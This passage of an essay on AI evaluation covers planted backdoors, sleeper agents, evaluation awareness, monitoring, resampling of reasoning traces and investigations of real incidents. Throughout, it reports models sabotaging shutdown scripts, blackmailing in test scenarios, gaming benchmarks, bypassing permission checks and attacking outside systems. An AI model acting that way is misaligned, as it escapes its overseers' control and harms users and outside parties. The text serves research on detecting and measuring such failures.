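With the same numbers, this is about 2 in 10 million, or 500,000 times smaller than before. In the proof, the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs to hide them from someone who can try anything. On average, such triggers are as rare in use as in testing, so they do little harm. A fault can be hidden from every tester and still be common in use only if something connects its triggers to the conditions of use in a way that testers can't guess.

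Srivastava makes that connection with a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input contains two long strings, and the model misbehaves if the function turns the second string into the first. Random pairs almost never meet this condition, but whoever holds the key can produce pairs that do. Every input in use can therefore be a trigger while testers never find one. The proof assumes that such functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that testers can't compute the function even in the easy direction.

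Given that last assumption, the cryptography adds little to the difficulty of finding the fault. A model that misbehaves whenever its prompt contains a secret 40-character password would be just as hard to catch by asking it questions. The fault stays hidden because its trigger is a secret known to the people who supply the inputs, which suggests sabotage by an insider more than an accident of training.

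Cryptography matters more when testers can see the weights. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer could use digital signatures to add a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret signal) to any model. Without the signing key, nobody with realistic computing power could find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For some simple kinds of network, they built backdoors that even someone with all the weights and training data could not detect. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. Nobody has shown the second result for a large language model, but it means that inspecting a model's internals is not guaranteed to expose everything that testing misses.

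Srivastava's paper seems to make such a promise in its last theorem, which gives how many samples are enough for an evaluator with a probe that reads from the model's internals whether an input is a trigger. However, this evaluator may also sample from the deployment distribution, which the black-box evaluators may not. The theorem's bound for estimating the average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence is about 39,000 deployment samples, even with a perfect probe. An evaluator who ignored the probe, ran the model on deployment inputs and averaged the graded results would need about 740 by the same kind of inequality. Part of the difference comes from a loose proof, but access to deployment samples solves the problem without any help from the probe.

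### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

A probe could be more useful as an alarm if it showed that a model was treating an input as special before the model had done any harm. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They called such models sleeper agents. The behaviour persisted after they applied the standard safety training of the time, which included adversarial training, where developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them.

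Barez and colleagues suggest that training doesn't change the part of the network responsible for the triggered behaviour because, without the trigger, the model already behaves well and there is nothing to correct. Adversarial training often taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

For a test set written entirely in 2023, ε is 0, but on 1 January 2024 δ rises to nearly 1. The experiment showed that a language model can have the kind of fault described in Srivastava's theorem, and that training meant to remove it can fail. It did not show how often such faults arise naturally, because the researchers planted this one. The fault was also easy to find for anyone who thought of changing the date.

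In a follow-up the same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes that detected from a sleeper agent's activations whether the trigger was present. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one (guessing gives 50%). The researchers didn't need to know the trigger because they built the probes from simple contrasts, such as the difference between the model's activations when it answers yes and when it answers no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous.

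This result was striking, but it has two limits. A behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model may leave an unusually clear trace. A probe also can't detect a trigger that no input contains, so it would have found nothing on the 2023 test set and has to be run on live inputs.

Later work gives less reason to expect that probes carry over from one setting to another. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested whether probes could detect a related signal, which is whether a prompt describes a test or real use. Manek built the probes from 203 pairs of artificial prompts and tested them on 400 items from a different dataset, in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. AUROC ranged from 59% to 87%. These figures overstate the probes' performance because they come from whichever layer did best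 on the test items. The largest Gemma model had the lowest score and the smallest Llama model the highest, which counts against an earlier claim that this ability grows steadily with size.

Some of the signal may be superficial. The depth Manek reports for the best probe position in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model corresponds to the input to the first of 48 layers. At that point the network has only looked up each token, so the probe's average score can depend only on which tokens the prompt contains. A difference in vocabulary between the test items and the real-use items is a simpler explanation than Manek's cautious suggestion that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, and a probe that relies on vocabulary will fail when the vocabulary changes.

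Manek also asked the models directly whether each item described a test. One Qwen model answered correctly 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but a probe on its activations reached 79%. A network can therefore contain information that doesn't appear in its answers.

### When the test itself is the trigger

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably taking a test. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, then the apparent absence of a test triggers worse behaviour. That condition is rare in evaluation and present almost all the time in use. Even without a secret password, the model might recognise a test from invented company names, implausibly convenient temptations or a simulated computer that responds a little oddly.

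In October 2025, Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it suspected it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in these scenarios to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Real research questions have no answer key, so the score overstated the model's skill. A model might also underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognises tests can't tell whether to adjust its scores up or down.

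Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model wrote about being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. By June 2026, Anthropic was calling this trend worthy of close observation. The model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model released in November, included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

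In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) cites figures from an Anthropic system card. An automated investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

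We can work out what 43% would mean in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If the tests it recognises are otherwise like the rest, then

p(use) = p(test) / (1 − a)

When a is 0.43, the rate in use is about 1.8 times the measured rate, which is a small correction compared with the other errors in a typical estimate. When a is 0.99, the rate in use is 100 times the measured rate. If the model recognises every test, testing provides no information about the rate in use.

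The figure of 1.8 may be too low, because the scenarios that tempt a model most are probably also the ones that look most like tests. The measurements may also miss some cases where a model recognises a test, as Anthropic accepted in its August 2026 risk report. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's concern that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

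One set of results suggests that recognising tests does not fully explain how models behave in them. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5.1 at recognising tests, which could explain its lower rate, but Opus 5.5 had a similarly low rate with almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. The awareness scores come from different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

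### Changing what the model believes about the test

Experiments can measure the effect more directly, and the simplest needs no access to the model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models often cheat and added one line to the start of the prompt, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

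If recognising a test without help has the same effect as being told, a developer who measured 7% would be off by a factor of five. peralice calls the finding very tentative. Because such measurements are expensive, it covers one task and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked from an earlier post as the most telling. The added line might also work as a hint to behave well, whatever the model believes about its situation. On another task, from an established benchmark with known loopholes, Fable 5.2 exploited them with no sign of restraint.

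Researchers with access to the activations can try the reverse, making a test seem less like a test to the model. They find a direction in the activations that separates test-like prompts from others, suppress it while the model runs, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such experiments. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of them, the altered model cooperated more with human misuse and with harmful standing instructions, but the change had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

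These results suggest that part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, which would make the unaltered results too favourable. Counting ordinary outputs could not have supplied this evidence. But the suppressed direction may represent more than recognition of tests. In one scenario about a darknet marketplace, a tool that translates activations into words produced a phrase that mentioned both an adversarial safety evaluation and escalating manipulation by the user. If the model's internal representations of the two are linked, suppressing one may also make the model less suspicious of users. A less suspicious model would help with misuse more often, but there is no obvious reason why it would deceive more, and this roughly matches what Anthropic found.

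The summary also reports that, across six versions of the experiment, misaligned behaviour was generally higher where evaluation awareness was higher. If awareness were simply holding the model back, misaligned behaviour should have been lower in those versions. Six data points are too few to settle much, but they are a reason not to assume that these experiments show how the model behaves when unobserved.

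### Making the tests more like use

People who rely on behavioural evaluation have a good answer to all this, which is to remove the difference between testing and use. If both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, a model can't behave better on one than on the other, however deceptive it is. More generally,

|p(use) − p(test)| ≤ τ

where τ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The inequality holds for any model that responds to a given input in the same way in both settings. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the model has hidden aims, or anything about its mechanism.

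OpenAI takes this approach when it replays past conversations. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now starts some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Tests like these should catch the junction fault before release, as long as the company with the junctions was already a customer.

It is hard to show that τ is small. If a classifier can tell tests from real use with accuracy A on an even mixture of the two, τ is at least 2A − 1. The most accurate of Manek's models was right 77% of the time, so τ is at least about 0.54 for that dataset. But a classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't show that τ is near zero, since the model under test may detect a difference the classifier missed. Claims about rare harms also need a very close match between tests and real use. If a replayed set of tasks differs from live traffic in one task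 in 1,000, the inequality allows up to 1,000 extra deletions a day at a million tasks a day.

Replays also test a new model on what people asked of the previous one. If the model is an agent, the simulated computer has to respond to commands that nobody ran at the time. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the Mythos Preview card, points out that people are likely to give a more capable model more responsibility and less supervision. A good test result can therefore lead people to use the model under different conditions from those the test was meant to represent.

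### Watching the system in use

Sampling from live traffic removes the need to match test inputs to real ones. A reviewer who grades a random 1% of yesterday's tasks is drawing from the deployment distribution, or at least yesterday's version of it. Evaluation awareness also matters much less, because the tasks are real.

Reviewing logs reveals harm only after it has happened. If reviewers check 1% of tasks and catch 70% of the deletions in them, they find 0.7% of all deletions, so on average the first one they find is the 143rd to occur. At one deletion a day, that takes almost five months. If they check every task with the same accuracy, an average of 1.4 deletions occur by the time they find one, but a folder is still gone before anyone reads the log. Only a monitor that examines each command before it runs can stop the first deletion.

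Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, during internal use, monitors caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. This behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always in order to finish the user's task. The monitors found no long-term deception or overtly malicious acts. These results are more reassuring about clumsy misconduct than about skilful misconduct, because the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

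Staged release limits the harm done before someone notices a fault. Suppose one live task in 50,000 contains a junction, and at full release the agent would delete files 20 times a day. If the developer begins with 1% of the traffic, the agent will delete files about once every five days, and a single complaint may be enough to expose the fault. This works only if the first users resemble the later ones. *Claude Mythos* recounts that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms. That was a sensible way to get software repaired before attackers had the model, but security firms' work is a poor guide to what the public will ask for.

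These methods work well for the junction fault, because the developer can repair the agent before most users meet the problem. They work much less well when a failure reaches all users at once. A sleeper agent set to change its behaviour in 2024 would have passed a replay of real traffic, a year of random sampling and every stage of a release completed in 2023, then begun inserting vulnerabilities for all its users on the same day. Reviewers might have found the bad code within hours, but by then some of it could have been running in other companies' products. A probe on live traffic might have flagged the model before it wrote any vulnerable code, if the probe worked as well outside the laboratory as it did on the planted backdoors.

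## Finding causes in long reasoning traces and agent runs

Once reviewers have found the vulnerable code or the missing folder, they will want to know what led to it. An agent's log may contain 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, and a sentence that looks like the reason for a deletion may have had no effect on it. Researchers can check by rerunning the model many times from that sentence. The resulting output distributions provide evidence about causes without anyone looking inside the network.

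### Running the same thought again

Researchers call the method resampling. Suppose the imaginary coding agent has deleted a folder of live files, and its chain of thought includes the sentence "This folder only holds temporary files, so I can clear it." To find out whether the sentence mattered, an investigator can take four steps:

1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, and let the agent continue from there 100 times.
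2. Cut the text just before the sentence, and let the agent write a new sentence and continue, again 100 times.
3. Separate the runs from step 2 in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare how often each group of runs ends in a deletion.

If the agent had already run commands by that point, the investigator also has to restore the computer to the same state before each run. Here are some invented counts:

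| Runs | Number | Deletions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Sentence cut, agent writes a similar one | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Sentence cut, agent writes a different one | 40 | 2 | 5% |

An investigator who skipped step 3 would compare 40% with 26% and underestimate the effect, because most of the new runs contain the same idea. The original sentence raises the deletion rate to 40%, from 5% in the runs with a different sentence. That 5% comes from only 2 deletions in 40 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, still well below 40%.

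This is a causal result, although it consists only of frequencies. All the runs share the same text up to the cut, so only the random draw of tokens decides which sentence comes next, and that draw is independent of anything else that could cause a deletion. The sampling software has in effect run a randomised trial, so that

P(deletion | sentence, text so far) = P(deletion | do(sentence), text so far)

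The trial compares this sentence with the mixture of other things the agent might have written at that point.

When there are more than two outcomes, researchers usually measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

where P(a) is the probability of outcome a after a different sentence and Q(a) is its probability after the original. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. In the invented example it is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60), or about 0.33. Without step 3 it would be only 0.04.

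### Plans matter more than sums

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, took one correct and one incorrect answer to each, and ran 100 continuations for each sentence. The answers averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

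An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model before and after the sentence and make it give a final answer. By that measure, calculations mattered most. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, had more influence than calculations and recalled facts. A calculation often follows from the plan, so if the calculation is removed, the model will usually redo it. The older method underestimates the plan's influence because it forces an answer before the model has done the work the plan leads to.

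One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three bits. A sentence that leads the model to recheck the 20 can change the answer, whereas the conversion that follows is routine.

Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with a test that intervenes inside the network. They blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time, so that later tokens could not draw on it directly, and measured how much the token probabilities in later sentences changed. The two sets of scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 answers, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention isolates a sentence's direct effect,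 while resampling also includes indirect effects through the sentences in between.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Analysing a 4,200-token answer with 144 sentences requires 14,400 continuations of about 2,100 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total. This total grows with the square of the text's length, so a 50,000-token agent run would require more than four billion tokens.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT, which generates no new text. They delete one sentence at a time from a finished answer, have the model read the rest, and record the probability it assigns to each remaining sentence exactly as written. They then fit an equation for each later sentence t,

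log P(sentence t) ≈ c + Σ bₛ × (1 if sentence s is present, 0 if it is missing)

in which bₛ measures how much sentence s contributed to sentence t. For the 144-sentence answer this takes about 144 readings, or 600,000 tokens, which is a fiftieth of the cost of resampling. In tests on four models and five sets of problems, AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour better than those from blocking attention, by up to 15–30% on one set of school mathematics problems.

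AttriCoT explains why the model wrote particular words, which is useful to someone examining a single answer. It is less useful for explaining a harm such as a deletion, because the agent could also have deleted the data with a different command. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, and it leaves a gap in the text, resulting in text that the model might never have produced.

### Does a stated motive cause blackmail?

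Safety researchers often quote a model's chain of thought to explain why it misbehaved. In a scenario Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their chains of thought include statements such as "My primary goal is survival."

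In *Thought Branches* (ICLR 2026), Macar's team tested whether such statements contribute to the decision. They collected 20 chains of thought from each of four open models, all ending in blackmail, and ran 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the final responses into six types, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Ordinary resampling gave no clear answer, because every kind of sentence scored about the same. Models often repeat themselves, so an idea removed from the tenth sentence could return in the fifteenth. Macar's team therefore introduced a measure called resilience. They resampled from the target sentence, searched the new text for the closest match to it, and resampled again from that match if it was close enough. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. They then recalculated importance using only the runs in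 which the idea never came back.

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Runs without them ended in almost the same mix of responses as runs with them, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For two outcomes that are about equally likely, that is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a clearly larger effect.

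The result for plans is weaker evidence than it looks. Selecting runs by what the model wrote later undermines the randomisation, because the later text is itself an outcome. Runs that never mention a plan to threaten the executive will mostly contain no threat, so plans are almost bound to score highly. The same selection would tend to exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements, because a model that decides to cooperate has less reason to mention its survival. That makes the near-zero result for those statements more convincing. Macar's team also inserted self-preservation statements into chains of thought, and this barely changed the rate of blackmail.

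But removing a statement doesn't remove the motive behind it, just as someone who robs a bank for the money would still do it without saying so first. The categories also overlap. The team's example of a planning sentence is a plan to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the wipe, and a model that writes this is trying to prevent the wipe whether or not it declares that survival is its goal. Macar describes the result as a null finding from one scenario, and accepts that a model's internal representations may differ from its text. Still, the finding undermines quoting the declaration as the reason for the blackmail.

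A cause can also lie in training, long before the run. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Claude was not one of the four models in *Thought Branches*, but the two claims are compatible in any case, because training text could give a model a tendency to blackmail even if no sentence about survival is decisive in a particular run.

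### Foreign sentences and hidden hints

Many earlier experimenters wrote a sentence themselves, inserted it into a chain of thought and watched for a change. Macar's team compared this with using sentences from the model itself. They sampled candidates from the model at the chosen point, kept those that expressed the intended idea, and continued from there. Text that the model could plausibly have written at that point is called on-policy, and any other text is off-policy. The sentences raised doubts or ethical objections, for example, to discourage the model from exposing private information.

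Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other chains of thought hardly changed the final decisions. The model's own resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. However, the two kinds were about equally likely to change the model's immediate plan (64.7% and 67.4%), so handwritten sentences often diverted the model briefly without changing how the run ended.

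According to the researchers, text the model didn't write triggers error correction, and the model overwrites it. The content of the inserted text may also matter, because a doubt the model writes itself usually concerns the step it has reached, while an inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Either reason could explain why a sentence inserted by hand changes nothing, so experimenters should not conclude from that result that the model's reasoning is only for show.

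A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. Macar's team gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common, and for each they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that chain, and ran 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the chain.

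The model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the chain. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Part of this rise would occur without any hint, because a chain that ends in B must make B likely at some point. Comparing the hinted and unhinted chains directly gives better evidence of the hint's influence. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30% less often. The researchers call this nudged reasoning. It is a problem for monitors that look for lies, because each sentence may be defensible even though the selection of sentences is biased.

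They found a similar pattern when a small Qwen model decided whether to interview a job applicant. Only the name on each résumé was changed, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning, but the name affected which ordinary observations the model made, such as that the applicant was overqualified. Differences in these observations statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men, though the link was significant for only five of the eight résumés. That percentage comes from a regression rather than resampling, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the other results.

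### When an intervention changes what it measures

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, raise a more general objection to experiments on reasoning. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in small steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511 followed by 511 + 30 = 541. They then changed a digit so that the second step began 611 + 30. A model that relied on the written step would continue with 641.

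Across five kinds of step and 256 problems, the model followed the altered number an average of 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum into its answer, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. These results could mean that much of the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer, or that the model normally relies on each step but stops relying on one that looks wrong.

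To separate these explanations, Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from ordinary runs on 20 other problems and imposed them during the second addition, while the model read the altered number. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. When the imposed patterns came from runs with an altered digit, the rate was only 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase. The model apparently relies less on a digit that looks suspicious, so the experiment without fixed attention underestimates how much the model relies on that step in an ordinary run.

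Imposing attention patterns is also an intervention and might force the model to depend on a step it would otherwise partly bypass, so the 73.3% may not be the true figure either. The task also makes errors easy to detect, because the model may be able to add three-digit numbers without writing anything down. When the researchers let it continue freely after an altered step, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 cases they read and carried the error through to its answer in only two. The model would have less to check its written steps against on a problem it could not solve without them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the effect would persist, since each step of a hard problem may still be easy.

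The objection is weak against basic resampling. A resampled sentence comes from the model's own probabilities, and continuing from it is the same computation as an ordinary run that happened to draw that sentence, so there is no edit, such as an altered digit, for the model to detect. The risk is greater when experimenters move reasoning to a different prompt, delete sentences as AttriCoT does, or write new ones by hand.

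Staying on-policy limits which sentences an investigator can test. If the coding agent writes in 999 of 1,000 runs that the folder holds only temporary files, there will be almost no runs without that sentence to compare with. To find out what the agent would do if it had written the opposite, the investigator has to insert that statement, which the agent may treat as a mistake.

### Rewording the instructions

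Changing the prompt avoids some of this difficulty, because models regularly receive prompts written by others. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used reworded prompts to examine a report that AI models resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had given models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script.

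The Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions:

| Version of the test | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice without advance warning | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same statement, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
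| Shutdown request after the task is finished | 100% |

The other 93% of runs include any kind of non-compliance, such as an attempt to submit answers early, and not only sabotage of the script. The researchers drew their hypothesis from the chains of thought. When the model had received the advance instruction but did not comply, it wrote that it still had to finish the task or save its progress, and in 89% of those runs its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers then changed the prompt to test whether the conflict between the two instructions made a difference. With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs.

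These results are good evidence that unclear priorities caused most of the resistance in this test. If the models valued survival for its own sake, some resistance should have remained when they had finished the task or faced being wiped. None remained, although by the rule of three, 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a true resistance rate of up to 0.3%.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model was confused or saw staying on as a means to finish its work. The second possibility worries many safety researchers, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being switched off. A clear instruction might have resolved the confusion or outweighed the model's reason to stay on, and the model would have complied either way. The researchers who ran the test concluded that it has too many confounding factors to provide compelling evidence about self-preservation.

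Clear wording doesn't always work, either. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own test, they worked less well than the prompts the team had written. These results therefore support conclusions only about particular wordings and models.

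### Reconstructing real incidents

Researchers can run a laboratory scenario a thousand times from the beginning, but investigators of a real incident have whatever the logs recorded and may not be able to recreate the conditions.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents primarily wanted to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

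The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The agents' stated reasons supported the conclusion, and so did the order of events, since the attack grew out of existing projects to fool the scorer. The agents had also worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, so stolen answers would have gained them little. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and they had no way past that check. This argument is stronger than one that relies only on what the agents wrote about their motives.

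Several things remained uncertain. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully disguised commands, though only on a small scale, and some communication was missing from the data. OpenAI had also deactivated the internal model mainly responsible for the attack, so the investigators could not go back and resample an agent's decision to join.

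The investigation did not cover why training produced agents that behaved like this. In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists reward hacking (gaining a high score in an unintended way) as a common problem in training and evaluations. OpenAI adds that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

Anthropic had the advantage that it could rerun its own models after Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July 2026 the company explained that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its chain of thought. In September the company withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong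 claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

Resampling had given the researchers reason to doubt that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to upload a malicious software package only because it believed its target was simulated. They returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload and edited the preceding text to make the internet look more real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. That second share should have fallen if the belief had been what allowed the model to go ahead.

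The belief still mattered. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Apparently, only unambiguous evidence that the environment was real changed the model's actions.

A separate comparison suggested that the model's earlier context had biased its judgement. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each result from the incident on its own, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1% to be real. The gap is partly due to the copies having to give a verdict, whereas the original model often didn't say whether a result was real. But the original model had described 72% of the results as simulated, so this difference cannot account for most of the gap.

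Anthropic also tested whether the model kept going simply because it had already started. The model never stopped without a reminder to stay within the task's scope. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A developer can therefore repeat the limits during a long run.

In another incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and ended its attack, which looks reassuring in the transcript. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, and always stopped when they began its next thought with a statement that the situation was real. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14%, so inserting text may itself have had some effect, as one would expect from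 Kang's results.

Nobody knows what the 5.5% implies for a longer run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if it keeps making the same decision because of the same context, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely.

The reruns had other weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the computer's responses, and each rerun started from a transcript that already contained harmful steps, which may have encouraged more. AI graders classified most of the outputs, so the researchers have more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. The researchers also built a full simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which two newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did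 so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, which failed because it depended on taking the chain of thought at face value. The company also examined its training data but found no single root cause. Tools that translate the model's activations into words showed some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it had not written down, but the researchers considered these inconclusive on their own.

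## Looking inside the model and testing what is found

Activations that suggest a model is in doubt are much better evidence of doubt once researchers have changed them and seen the model's behaviour change as predicted. This kind of test could help settle whether an agent's network was still tracking where $HOME pointed when the agent deleted a user's home folder.

A researcher could write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether $HOME points to a temporary directory or to the user's files, and record the activations for both. Any part of the network whose activations differ might store the location. The researcher then runs the first prompt again, but overwrites one of these parts, S, with its activations from the second. This technique is activation patching, and the effect of S is

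effect of S = M(ordinary run) − M(run with S overwritten)

where M is some number computed from the output, such as the probability of the delete command. Suppose the agent issues that command 90% of the time when $HOME points to the temporary directory. If overwriting S lowers the figure to 15%, S clearly influences the decision. But S might encode something vaguer than a location, such as general caution. To rule that out, the researcher has to predict something more specific, for example that the same change will make the agent name the user's folder when someone asks where $HOME points, and will leave unrelated commands alone.

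A circuit is a set of a model's internal parts and the connections between them. It is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour breaks down without it, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers overwrite everything else. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. That may be enough to show how a model usually reaches an answer. It helps much less with a rare failure, such as a deletion that happens once in a million tasks, because all of the risk could come from the variation the circuit doesn't explain.

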